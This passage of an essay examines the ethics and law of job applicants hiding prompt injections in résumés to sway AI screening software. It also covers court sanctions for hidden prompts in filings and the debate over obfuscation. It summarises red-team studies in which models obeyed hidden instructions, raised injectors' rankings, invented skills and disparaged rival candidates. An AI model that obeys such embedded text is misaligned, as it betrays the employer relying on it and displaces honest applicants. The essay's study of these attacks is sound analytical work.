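In a second experiment, new participants could choose between the call and the form. They split almost evenly, but they were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in an earlier round. Some of the people who claimed more wins were just lucky, but luck wouldn't give them a reason to avoid the call, so the pattern probably comes from those who had lied.

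The main experiment dates from 2013 and 2014, drew its participants from a pool at two Zurich universities, and concerned coin tosses, which are unrelated to a person's career. Maréchal and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference between telephone and computer, but those studies changed the human presence and the mode of communication together. The experiment does closely match hiring in one way, because the participants who used the form knew there were people behind it. A human experimenter dealt with participants at some point in every condition.

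Employers' software may also catch a cheat, which could not happen in the coin-toss experiment. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants privately saw a random number and were paid more for reporting a higher one. A person or a machine might then check the report, and liars risked a penalty. Participants cheated about as much with a machine as with a person when they knew the rules for checking. When the rules were vague, they cheated more if the checker was a machine, and tended to either report honestly or tell the largest possible lie. Job applicants usually face vague rules too, because they rarely know what the software looks for.

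People will also cheat through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people requested more cheating when they could get an AI system to do it without giving it precise instructions. The nearest parallel in hiring is an applicant who asks a chatbot to get her résumé past the filter without asking how.

Given these results, an applicant's clear conscience is rather poor evidence that she has done nothing wrong. In the Zurich experiment, a false report cost the researchers two francs per toss whether participants made it by phone or on a form, and only their discomfort seems to have differed.

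### The elements of fraud

In the United States and other common-law countries, a civil claim for fraud generally requires a knowingly false representation of fact. The representation must be material, meaning important enough to affect the decision, and the other party must have relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The criminal offence in section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* requires less. A person commits it by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss.

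| Element | False certificate | Bare instruction | Does section 2 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False representation | Yes | Not an express one, though perhaps an implied one | Yes |
| Materiality | Yes, if the job calls for the certificate | Arguable | Not as a separate element |
| Reliance | Yes, if the employer used the resulting score | Yes, if the model obeyed and the employer used the score | No |
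| Loss | Possible, if the employer hires someone who cannot do the work | Hard to show if the applicant is qualified | No, intention is enough |

A civil claim over the certificate is weakest on loss. An employer that discovers the truth at the interview has lost only an hour, and one that hires Dana gets the work it pays for if Dana is competent.

The bare instruction is a weak basis for a fraud claim because it asserts no fact. An employer could reply that submitting a résumé implies that it contains only what a reader can see. Spader relied on a similar premise about court filings, but he was enforcing a litigant's duty of good faith and did not have to decide whether Elliott had committed fraud.

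Whether listing skills in hidden text is fraud therefore depends largely on whether the applicant has them. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a briefing by employment lawyers, describes the data injections in the hireEZ study as fabricated skills, phantom credentials and the like, but the study did not establish that the skills were fabricated. An applicant who uses hidden text to list skills she has makes no false claim about herself, so a fraud case against her would be hard to build.

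### Representations made to a machine

British fraud law was drafted to cover representations made only to a machine. Under section 2(5) of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a court may treat a representation as made if someone submits it, or anything implying it, to equipment built to receive, pass on or answer messages, with or without human involvement. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the main purpose as ensuring that fraud can be committed by making a representation to a machine that responds without human involvement. An applicant tracking system receives applications and often answers them, so it very probably counts as such equipment.

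No one has to believe the representation, either. In the notes' example, a person pays with a card he has no authority to use, and it does not matter whether the merchant is deceived. By the same reasoning, Dana could commit the offence by hiding a false certificate even if the software discarded it, provided she acted dishonestly and hoped to earn a salary by it.

Section 2(5) is less useful against a bare instruction. It deals with the objection that no person was addressed, but there must still be a representation about fact, law or somebody's state of mind, and an order to rate Dana highly is not one. A prosecutor would have to argue that the file implied something untrue or misleading, for instance that it was an ordinary résumé. That argument is reasonable, though it stretches the law to cover an instruction. Under the Act, a representation can be implied, and a misleading one counts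 as false if the person making it knows that it might mislead.

### Computer-misuse law

Laws against computer misuse mostly punish people who enter or interfere with a system without authorisation. The American lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that job applicants do not have the special duties that lawyers have, but that their conduct might still support claims for fraud, unfair competition or improper computer access. They cite no case in which an employer has won such a claim against an applicant.

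An employer would have some difficulty with the access claim. It invited Dana to upload a file, and her instruction doesn't give her access to anything. It only changes a score that the software was going to produce anyway. The employer could say that it invited a résumé and not a command, which would raise the question of how far an invitation to upload a document extends. Its case would be much stronger if the hidden text made an AI agent send out other applicants' data, because the invitation clearly would not cover that.

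### What courts have decided

No court is known to have ruled on a résumé containing hidden instructions to an AI. The known rulings on hidden instructions to AI evaluators and similar tools concern court filings.

The first reported sanction came from a Brazilian labour court on 12 May 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert by the law firm Kilpatrick. The court fined two lawyers 10% of the claim and referred them for discipline because they had hidden text in a petition to influence the court's AI system.

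Spader ruled on Elliott on 6 August. He could find no American decision directly on point, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). He relied instead on the court's inherent authority and on the good-faith certification that every filer must give. His court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect, but he held that the attempt itself was wrong. Elliott had also kept hiding messages after a warning, and said the later ones were a joke.

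The penalty was mild. Elliott may no longer file electronically and must bring paper documents to the clerk's office, but his case continues. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work. He also welcomed the honest use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer.

Brazil's Supreme Court considered its first case of a hidden prompt in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso de prompt*, reports that two justices voted to fine a lawyer 3,242 reais, twice the monthly minimum wage. The lawyer admitted hiding the text and said that his client had not known. He said he had acted in distress because the lower courts had not examined his argument. That complaint, which many job applicants share, did not persuade the two justices. One of them,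 Cristiano Zanin, who said he does not use AI in his own analysis, also reported the lawyer to the bar and to federal prosecutors. Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported on 1 October that the other justice, Alexandre de Moraes, had fined a different lawyer 5,000 reais.

These decisions are a weak guide to what would happen to Dana. Lawyers and litigants owe courts a duty of candour, whereas an applicant owes an employer no duty that strict unless she signs a declaration on the application form. But Spader's reasoning is relevant to the moral question, because he found a hidden instruction dishonest without finding that it contained a false statement or that it had worked.

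### Rejection and dismissal

Most applicants who use a hidden prompt are more likely to be rejected than sued. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* reports recruiters' warnings that a hidden prompt will probably get an applicant rejected.

An employer that finds the hidden text after hiring someone may also dismiss them. In most of the United States, employers can dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't illegal, so they don't need to prove fraud. Where the law requires a good reason, as in much of Europe, a false certificate is a much stronger reason than a hidden instruction, especially if the job required the certificate. The longer the employee has done the job well, the harder it is to argue that the instruction led the employer to hire the wrong person, though the employer could still say it no longer trusts them.

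### Unlawful and wrong

If a court decided that Dana's bare instruction made no representation, she would not have committed fraud under section 2, but she would still have led a recruiter to rely on a score she had secretly tampered with. This gap exists because legislators wrote fraud statutes to deal with false claims. Until recently, a person who wanted a good score from a machine had to feed it false facts, because they couldn't simply tell it what to conclude. Connecticut's rules on AI in court were months old when Elliott filed his motions, and Spader acknowledged that their drafters had not thought of this either.

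The law can also be stricter than morality, so an applicant may have a moral excuse that is not a defence under any statute. In Britain, a false certificate can be a crime even if no one read it and it harmed nobody, and further laws against false statements protect lenders.

The size of a penalty also does not show how wrong an act was. Elliott ignored a judge's warning and kept his right to a hearing, while an applicant whom Park catches once is rejected. Some difference is reasonable, because a court owes a litigant more than an employer owes an applicant. But a recruiter who finds a hidden list of skills does not yet know whether the applicant lied or just wrote "pay queries" and worried about the filter. She could find out by asking about the skills.

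## Fairness to the other applicants

Questioning Dana about her hidden skills would do nothing for an applicant who had already lost an interview because her résumé rose above his. He may have a complaint even if the employer has none, for instance because it treats applicants so badly that it has lost any claim to their honesty. His complaint rests on five claims:

1. An employer has a limited number of interviews and jobs to give.
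2. An injection that moves one applicant up the ranking therefore moves others down.
3. Those others have done nothing wrong and have not agreed to bear the cost.
4. They have no more power over the employer's software than the applicant who injects.
5. It is wrong to improve one's chances at the expense of such people, by a means they have not accepted, unless something special justifies it.

The words about means are necessary because every successful applicant displaces somebody. If Dana learns SQL and overtakes a rival, Carlos, he has no complaint, even though he has done nothing wrong and has no power over the software. By applying, he accepted that he might lose to someone who looked better on evidence the employer could check, but not to someone who had secretly told the software what to conclude.

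The fourth claim is aimed at applicants who see hidden text as a way for the weak to resist the strong. The employer will fill its vacancy either way, perhaps with a slightly worse employee, so the hidden text mostly harms another applicant.

The first claim is sometimes false. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above a fixed mark, nobody else loses an interview because of Dana's injection. But the employer may later raise the mark, and applicants who would have passed the old one could then miss out.

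### Ten applicants and three interviews

Suppose the software ranks ten applicants from first to tenth. The ranks always add up to 55, so if Dana rises four places, the other nine must fall a total of four places.

Suppose Carlos is third, Dana is seventh, and the recruiter interviews the top three. Dana's hidden instruction lifts her to third, so Carlos and the three people just below him each fall one place. Carlos loses his interview. The other three lose nothing that matters, because they weren't going to get one.

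If the instruction had instead lifted Dana from ninth to fifth, four applicants would still have dropped one place each, but nobody would have lost an interview. Dana cannot tell in advance which will happen, but she hides the text hoping to reach the top three, and if she succeeds, another applicant loses an interview.

The loss is harder to see if the ten applicants are equally good and luck decides their order. Each has a 30% chance of an interview. An instruction that always puts Dana first raises her chance to 100% and leaves the other nine competing for two interviews, with a 22% chance each. Each of them loses about eight percentage points, and together they lose the 70 points that Dana gains. If there were 500 applicants and 50 places, each of the others would lose less than a fifth of a percentage point. Someone still loses a place, but injection can feel victimless because each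 person's chance falls so little and the one who loses the place never finds out.

### How far an injection moves an applicant

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect. They gave a language model an advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten invented résumés, and asked it to rank all ten without ties. The résumés shared a template and differed only in details related to quality, mainly years of experience. The researchers shuffled the résumés in every round and compared the rankings with and without injected text. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from China.

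The experiment tested two kinds of text, neither of which added a qualification. One was a sentence of general praise, which counts as data injection because it gives no instruction. The other was an instruction to place the candidate above everyone else. The models received plain text, so the experiment shows what an injection does once it reaches the model, but not how often hidden text reaches it.

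In the equal pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the mixed pool, five had ten years and five had five, so even the less experienced candidates were qualified. The test ran for 100 rounds, with one candidate at a time using prompt injection.

| Who injects | Model | Praise: average places gained | Praise: share who rose | Instruction: average places gained | Instruction: share who rose |
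|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 86% | 4.1 | 85% |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 7% | 2.4 | 60% |
| A stronger candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 59% | 2.0 | 79% |
| A stronger candidate | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 14% | 1.0 | 49% |
| A weaker candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 41% | 6.5 | 93% |
| A weaker candidate | GPT-4o-mini | About 0 | 7% | 2.6 | 46% |

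A gain of 4.2 places is close to the maximum in the equal pool. The average rank among ten candidates is 5.5, so an injection that always led to first place would gain 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, one sentence of praise took an ordinary candidate almost to the top, and the other nine lost a combined 4.2 places.

The figures for praise with GPT-4o-mini in the equal pool look doubtful. The unrounded average gain of 0.638 places and success rate of 7.4% are consistent only if the successes averaged a gain of at least 8.6 places, and the maximum is nine. The safest conclusion is that praise had little effect on that model.

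Weaker candidates gained much more than stronger ones from an explicit instruction, mostly because they had further to rise. If DeepSeek ordinarily ranked the five experienced candidates on top, their average starting place was third, and they could gain at most two places on average. The weaker five started at eighth on average and could gain at most seven. Both groups came close to their limit, so the instruction moved almost any candidate to the top, regardless of experience.

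Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. That understates this case, in which a weaker candidate would usually have outranked nearly all the people with twice her experience.

The experiment covered one job and used years of experience as a crude measure of quality. Baxi and colleagues did not simulate interviews or track what happened to the candidates who had not injected. Those candidates' combined loss can be calculated, but the study does not show which of them lost out.

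A small demonstration suggests that manipulation may harm other applicants' reputations as well as their rank. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, gave two versions of the model Qwen 3 30B three invented applicants for a data science job. The best had a relevant doctorate, and the worst had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Both versions recommended the best applicant until Wirth hid text in the cashier's résumé telling the model to choose him and portray the others negatively. The standard version then credited him with skills he lacked. The version that reasons before answering wrote that he would fit in better and that the best applicant's research was too narrow. A recruiter who believed this would think less of her. Wirth did not measure how often the hidden text has these effects.

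### Tests on newer models

Newer models are not always harder to manipulate. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models grade résumés one at a time as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and counted how often injected text raised the grade. The grade rose about 91% of the time with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 39% with the older GPT-4o mini. With GPT-5 mini, the rate fell from about 95% on the lowest setting to about 20% on a high one. How easy a model is to manipulate can therefore depend on how much reasoning the employer pays for.

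Mu and colleagues found that hidden keywords were the least effective method with nearly every model. On GPT-5 mini's high setting, hidden keywords succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 17% for invented experience and 21% for instructions. Most real injections are hidden content such as skills, so the typical injector may displace fewer people than the experiments with instructions suggest. But the study tested language models alone, and hidden keywords could have much more effect when an employer's software searches for keywords first.

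The most recent test suggests that employers can now prevent most of the displacement caused by instructions in résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The instructions succeeded about 96% of the time when the employer's software had no controls, but less than 6% of the time when the software marked off the résumé from the employer's instructions and specified who could change the rules. An employer that leaves out such controls shares the blame if Carlos loses his interview. Dana cannot see whether the controls are there, so she knowingly takes the same risk with his chances either way.

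### What happens when everyone injects

Baxi and colleagues also varied the number of injectors in the equal pool from one to ten. With DeepSeek, the average gain fell steadily as more candidates injected, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten had done so. Instructions to GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. Some of this was inevitable, because the ten ranks always add up to 55, so the average gain must be zero if all ten inject.

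Injection won't necessarily die out as it spreads. Suppose injecting always lifts people above those who don't inject, and luck decides the order within each group. Real models don't behave this simply, but the simplification makes the incentives clear.

| Number who inject | Average place of those who inject | Average place of those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None inject | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
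| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.5 | All inject |

As more people inject, each injector gains less and each honest applicant loses more, compared with when nobody injects. If none of the other nine applicants injects, Dana can move from an average place of 5.5 to first by injecting. If all nine inject, she comes tenth if she stays honest and averages 5.5 if she joins them. Injecting improves her average place by 4.5 however many others do it, and the same is true for every applicant. But if all ten inject, each averages 5.5, the same as if nobody had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

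Immanuel Kant argued, roughly, that a person should act only on a principle she could want everyone to act on. The principle "Hide an instruction to get ahead of the others" fails this test, because nobody would get ahead if everyone did it.

On its own, however, this reasoning would imply that practising for interviews is wrong, which nobody believes, since practice also stops giving anyone an advantage once everyone does it. One difference is that recruiters still learn about the candidates when everyone practises, and perhaps learn more, but they learn nothing about anyone from ten hidden instructions.

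The result also depends on how Dana describes her principle. Suppose it is "add a true phrase that the software needs and has missed." If every qualified applicant did that, the ranking would become more accurate. Hiding the phrase undermines this benefit, because unqualified applicants could hide it too. The test therefore counts much more strongly against hidden instructions than against true keywords, and it doesn't count against true keywords that the recruiter can see.

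### Free-riding on honesty

A free-rider benefits from other people's restraint without showing any herself. Applicants benefit when employers can trust the text of a résumé, because otherwise applicants might have to sit a supervised test before anyone considered them. Dana relies on that trust when she puts an injection in her résumé, and it works best if the other applicants don't do the same. Practicing for an interview is different because it doesn't depend on anyone else following a rule.

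A defender could reply that applicants never agreed to a joint scheme, and that many refrain from injecting only because they have never heard of it or are afraid of getting caught. Dana is not exploiting those applicants' honesty, so the charge of free-riding is weaker in their case, though they can still lose their places to her. Free-riding is an additional wrong towards applicants who knew about the trick and chose not to use it.

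Injection can also hurt honest applicants through the defences employers adopt. When Mu and colleagues instructed the model to reject anyone attempting to cheat, successful attacks fell by 10.1% but false rejections rose by 12.5%. Special training did better, reducing successful attacks by 15.4% and increasing false rejections by 10.4%. hireEZ now uses both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors in its live systems, and about one in seven of the main detector's flags was probably wrong.

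This argument works better against spreading the technique than against any one applicant using it, because one applicant adds very little to the arms race. Its strength also depends on the defence. The controls that Roy and colleagues tested mostly stop the résumé's words from acting as instructions, without the software having to classify anyone as a cheat.

### Unequal ability to manipulate

Some people can manipulate an evaluator more easily than others because they have more money, time or knowledge. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models what happens when a decision-maker knows this and sets its pass mark accordingly.

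As a simplified example of the model, suppose anyone with a true score of at least 60 can do the job. Manipulation can add up to 20 points for people in an advantaged group, but only 5 for people in a disadvantaged group. If the employer sets the pass mark at 80, it judges the advantaged group correctly, because only those with a true score of at least 60 can reach it. But it rejects qualified people in the disadvantaged group whose true scores are between 60 and 75. If it sets the mark at 65, it judges the disadvantaged group correctly but accepts advantaged people with true scores as low as 45. Any mark between 65 and 80 produces both kinds of error.

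Hu and colleagues proved that, in their model, the only mistakes a sensible decision-maker makes are wrongly accepting some people who can manipulate easily and wrongly rejecting some who cannot.

Helping the disadvantaged group manipulate too, for instance by giving everyone the same injection tool, can backfire. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the decision-maker pays 44% of that group's manipulation costs, then raises its pass mark from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some qualified people in the group now fail who would have passed before, and nobody in either group is better off. In some cases, both groups and the decision-maker would prefer that nobody could manipulate. These results don't establish how often such outcomes occur.

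Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, looked at the cost to people who deserve to pass. They defined the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that such people must pay to be accepted:

*B*(*f*) = E[lowest cost of meeting rule *f*, given that the person deserves to pass].

They proved, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that a decision-maker can protect its accuracy against gaming only by increasing this burden. Injection can therefore harm others even when places are unlimited. If an employer suspects that scores are inflated and raises its pass mark from 70 to 80, an honest applicant who scores 75 now fails.

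Raising the pass mark can also increase the burden unequally. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Suppose two reliable borrowers score 55 and 65. If the pass mark is 58, the first needs three more points and the second needs none. If it rises to 68, the first needs 13 and the second needs three, so the difference in what they need grows from three points to ten. Milli and colleagues found that the gap between the two racial groups also widened as they raised the mark, although they assumed how hard each point was to gain and did not observe anyone gaming a score.

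These models fit hidden text imperfectly, because it costs almost nothing to add. A defender could say that it helps poorer applicants, who can't afford a résumé coach. But applicants also need to know what works and be able to survive getting caught, and someone with savings can risk a rejection more easily than someone whose rent is due. Baxi and colleagues also warn that people who already face barriers may have less access to coaching and AI tools. No study has measured whether injection in practice helps richer or poorer applicants more.

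The objection that injection is unequal also applies to open, legal practices such as preparation for American college entrance exams, Hu and colleagues' main example. Anyone who condemns injection because some people can do it more easily should have doubts about expensive coaching too.

### "Everyone does it"

An applicant who injects prompts may say she is only keeping up with the others. That would excuse her only if most of her actual rivals were doing the same and she had no honest way to avoid the disadvantage.

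The first condition is almost certainly false, since only about 1% of résumés contain an injection. At that rate, someone competing against nine others has a 91% chance of facing no other injector. There is also little sign of a group in which injection is normal. In the newer of Zhang and colleagues' two collections, the highest rate in any experience band was 1.40%, among people with 15 to 20 years of experience.

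If injection did become normal, Dana would have a better excuse, because an honest applicant would start near the bottom and she would be defending herself. But she would still be pushing down anyone who remained honest, so her excuse would be stronger if all the other applicants injected than if half of them did.

### "The ranking was already arbitrary"

The claim here is that if ten applicants are equally good and the software orders them by accident, none of them deserves to be third, including Carlos, so Dana took nothing that belonged to him.

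There is good evidence that rankings can be arbitrary. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose between two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. Given four résumés, the models were most likely to choose the strongest when it was last.

But a lottery is arbitrary too, and a person who rigs it still wrongs the other ticket-holders, because they had a right to the same chance as everyone else, even if none had a right to win. In the example with three interviews, Dana's instruction cuts each of the other applicants' chances of an interview from 30% to 22%.

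The reply works only if the applicants are equally good and the others have no claim to an equal chance. Dana can't check whether they are equally good, and her instruction would lift her over better candidates too. The others keep their claim even if the chances were already unequal because the software favours whichever file comes last. Every applicant, including Carlos, would then have a complaint against the employer. Shuffling the files, or drawing lots among people with similar scores, would make the chances fairer, while Dana's instruction would replace one unfair advantage with another for herself.

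### "I only took back my place"

The best of the three replies is that a qualified applicant may recover a place she lost through a software error. Suppose an accurate reading would have put Dana third, but the software put her seventh because she wrote "pay queries", and Carlos came third as a result. If Dana returns to third, Carlos loses an interview he would have had only because of that error. He has done nothing wrong, but he has little reason to complain. Cofone and Strandburg's idea of strategic error correction supports Dana.

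The reply holds only if the software misjudged her, an accurate reading would have earned her an interview, and the injection does not displace anyone who deserved one more than she did. If she belonged in fourth place, she would be taking an interview from the person who belonged in third. The difference between third and fourth is tiny, and she cannot see the other résumés.

The software may also have misread other people. Suppose another applicant, Esther, should have ranked second but came eighth because she too used plain English. Dana's injection does nothing for Esther. If several people have lost places unfairly, injection gives those places to whoever is willing to inject, who may not have the best claim to them.

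A true keyword meets these conditions better than an instruction because it is tied to Dana's record, though it may still rank her too high if the software overvalues the phrase. In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, the instruction moved candidates close to the top whether they had five years of experience or ten, and an applicant who wants only the place she deserves has no reason to ask for first place.

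## The case for obfuscation, and whether it extends to applications

Dana's best reply to Carlos depends on whether she deserved his interview. Another defence is that the employer has more power than she does. It knows a lot about her, while she knows almost nothing about its software and can neither inspect nor avoid it, so perhaps she is justified in interfering with it.

The best-developed argument of this kind defends obfuscation, which means adding confusing data to interfere with surveillance. Brunton and Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation* (2015) begins with a plane over Hamburg in the Second World War. The crew could not hide from radar, so they dropped strips of foil-backed paper, which filled the radar operator's screen with dots so that he couldn't tell which one was the plane.

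Helen Nissenbaum defends individuals who use obfuscation to mislead companies. She is also one of the three scholars who defined manipulation as hidden influence, when she was criticising companies that steer individuals.

### Knowledge, power and the cost of refusing

She and Finn Brunton first made the argument in their 2011 paper *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*. The argument rests on what they call information asymmetry in the book. A person walking past a security camera knows it is recording her, but she doesn't know who will watch the recording, and it may never occur to her that software could match her face or walk to a name. The people who hold such information often hold power over her too. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an extract from the book, Brunton and Nissenbaum write that these people "can deny us employment, deprive us of credit" and refuse us shelter.

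Collecting data can also move risk from the strong to the weak. Credit reports make lending safer for the lender, but the borrower now has to worry that someone will steal her identity or sell her records.

Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that few people who dislike data collection can opt out of it, because opting out now means doing without most credit and insurance, and often without a phone. They expect little help from companies, which profit from the data, or from legislators, who move slowly.

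That leaves small acts of interference, for which the book borrows the phrase "weapons of the weak" from the political scientist James Scott, who studied poor villagers in Malaysia. The villagers could rarely risk an open confrontation with the people who exploited them, so they worked slowly, pilfered and pretended not to understand orders. Brunton and Nissenbaum admit that someone who installs a browser extension is not in the position of a Malaysian peasant. Ethan Zuckerman, who moderated a discussion with Nissenbaum at MIT, said more bluntly that a tenured professor at a prestigious university is nowhere near as powerless. But he largely shared her sense of helplessness and took it as a sign that something had gone wrong with American politics.

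### TrackMeNot and AdNauseam

Nissenbaum helped build two obfuscation programs. She developed TrackMeNot in 2006 with Daniel Howe and Vincent Toubiana, after the US Justice Department asked Google for its search logs and a reporter identified people from "anonymous" logs that AOL had published. The program runs in the browser and sends the search engine extra queries that resemble a real person's. It takes its first search terms from web feeds and adds new ones from the results, so each user's list gradually diverges from everyone else's.

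Suppose someone makes 20 searches in a week, five of them about diabetes, and the program adds 180 on other subjects. The share about diabetes drops from 25% to 2.5%, and the search company cannot be sure that she typed any of the five. She still gets her results. However, the protection depends on the fake queries looking real, and security experts have told Nissenbaum that search engines may be able to pick them out.

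AdNauseam, which Nissenbaum created with Howe and the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv, hides the advertisements on a page and clicks on them in the background. A company that builds profiles from clicks then learns little about the user, because she seems to be interested in everything. An ordinary ad blocker would also protect her, but Howe and Nissenbaum's *Engineering Privacy and Protest* gives two reasons for clicking as well. False clicks make the pooled data less valuable, which may help people who don't use the program, and clicking is also a way to protest against tracking.

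These aims conflict. If the program clicks on everything, the protest is highly visible, but the company can recognise the user and discard her data. False clicks are harder to detect, and more likely to corrupt the pooled data, if the program clicks rarely. Users set the rate with a slider. By default, the program does not click on advertisements on sites that commit to not tracking visitors.

Google banned AdNauseam from its Chrome store in January 2017, saying that an extension must have a single clear purpose. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that its single purpose is to resist surveillance by advertising networks such as Google's. The effect of the clicks is unclear. Zuckerman expected advertising networks to filter out many of them, as they do with other automated clicks. But *The ad blocker that fights back* (Kiledjian 2025) reports that MIT Technology Review tested the program in 2021 and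 found that Google accepted many of the clicks and billed the advertisers.

### Dishonesty, waste and spoiled data

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a woman in the audience said it troubled her to hear deceit praised. Brunton and Nissenbaum don't deny that obfuscation misleads. They reply that most people accept some lies, for instance under duress or to prevent serious harm, so a good purpose can help justify misleading someone. But the obfuscator must also use proportionate means and consider whether something less harmful would work just as well.

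Other critics complain that fake queries waste bandwidth and server time. Brunton and Nissenbaum point out that nobody calls it waste when a person searches for "fantasy football", and that TrackMeNot uses very little bandwidth compared with online video. Critics who call the queries wasteful assume that protecting privacy is not a good use of a server, which is the point in dispute. Brunton and Nissenbaum would demand a much stronger justification for overloading a system until it stopped working.

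Neil Chilson, in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), objects that the servers belong to the search company, and that law and custom generally let owners decide what counts as a waste of their property. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against users of a service that invites the public to type in whatever they like.

False data can also spoil a database for everyone who relies on it. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer that this is wrong only if the data deserve protection. Putting false entries in a public health database is much harder to justify than confusing an advertiser's profile of your shopping. They also find it easier to defend people who spoil only the data about themselves.

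### Free-riding and ad-blocking

Someone who obfuscates may seem to be free-riding, because she uses a service without giving the data that other people provide in exchange for it. Brunton and Nissenbaum see no wrong in this if the method is freely available to everyone and using it leaves other people no worse off. If either condition fails, the obfuscator needs a further justification. The hardest case to justify is a secret method that harms the people who don't use it.

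Chilson thinks defenders of obfuscation should have asked what would happen if everyone used it, since a free service may close if its users give nothing in return.

Douglas (2022), in *(When) Is Adblocking Wrong?*, offers a more precise test for a similar problem. An ad blocker lets people read a website without seeing the advertisements that fund it. Douglas compares this with four other cases. A professor drinks the department's coffee but never puts money in the honesty box. A farmer keeps polluting a lake after agreeing with four neighbours to treat their waste water. A buyer on a second-hand site always bargains sellers down to their lowest price, though the site would close if everyone did. A reader never clicks on the advertisements that fund a news site. All four benefit from other people's contributions, but only the professor and the farmer seem to wrong anybody.

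Douglas considers three explanations. The first is that people who use the coffee machine accept a convention that everyone pays, whereas readers accept no convention that they must click on advertisements. The second is that it may be hard to stop people who don't pay from getting coffee or clean water. He doubts this one because the professor would still be in the wrong if the department could easily have fitted a coin slot. The third is that sharing the cost may be the best way to provide coffee or clean water, but relying on readers to click is probably not the best way to fund news.

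Ad-blocking is more like not clicking on advertisements. Readers haven't broadly accepted a rule against it, and there may be better ways to fund websites than advertisements that track people. Douglas concludes that people who block advertisements probably don't wrong other readers by free-riding, though they may still wrong a website's owner who has clearly forbidden it.

Hiding text in a résumé does worse on the same tests. Most applicants probably accept the rule that a résumé should contain only what a reader can see, and they are probably better off following it than facing the stricter checks that would replace it. An applicant who hides text therefore seems more like the professor with his free coffee than the reader who ignores advertisements.

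### From ethics to justice

Arguments about free-riding can end in a standoff, with the company and the user each accusing the other of taking something for nothing. Brunton and Nissenbaum think such disputes are really about how a society should distribute power and resources, so they turn to political philosophy.

Brunton and Nissenbaum take two principles from John Rawls. The first is that obfuscation must not violate other people's basic rights and liberties unless there is an equally weighty reason. This rules out one of their examples, in which a robber used a fake job advertisement to surround a bank with men dressed like him. The second is that where neither side has a clear ethical advantage, society should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In practice, this means favouring the worst-off, among whom they count people on the wrong side of an information asymmetry.

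Brunton and Nissenbaum take from Philip Pettit the idea that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even without using it. A lender that can refuse a loan because of a profile nobody can explain has this kind of power. They conclude that a just society leaves the weak an "escape hatch".

Chilson calls this argument "skeletal" because Rawls's theory is compatible with many different systems of property rights. The argument is also little help when both sides include weak people, as when Dana competes with Carlos.

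### What the critics would prefer

The law professors Richards and Hartzog (2017), in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, call obfuscation "second-best" privacy. They would prefer laws that make companies honest about how they use data, discreet with it, careful to protect it and loyal to the people it describes. They object that obfuscation leaves individuals to protect themselves, still requires them to trust somebody, such as the program's author, and spreads distrust by feeding companies false data. But they accept that it can help people who have no other option, and Brunton and Nissenbaum say that it cannot replace regulation, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much to expect from the law.

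Other critics doubt that the weak benefit most. Chilson argues that ordinary people already get most of their privacy from being obscure, so obfuscation is more useful to the famous and powerful. Brunton and Nissenbaum include among their own examples automated Twitter accounts that drowned out Russian protesters in 2011, but they reply that powerful people usually have better tools, such as lawyers and official secrecy. Herbert Burkert, in a mostly admiring review for Jotwell, doubts that obfuscation can shift the balance of power much and wonders whether it might worsen the imbalance.

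Chilson also thinks the book understates the costs. If an entire ethnic group falsified its census forms, for example, it might lose out when governments used the census to make policy. Zuckerman worried about small publishers that depend on advertising, and asked Nissenbaum to imagine that AdNauseam had put his own non-profit out of business. She joked, "Serves you right for working with those tracking-centric companies," but he hoped for a fuller answer.

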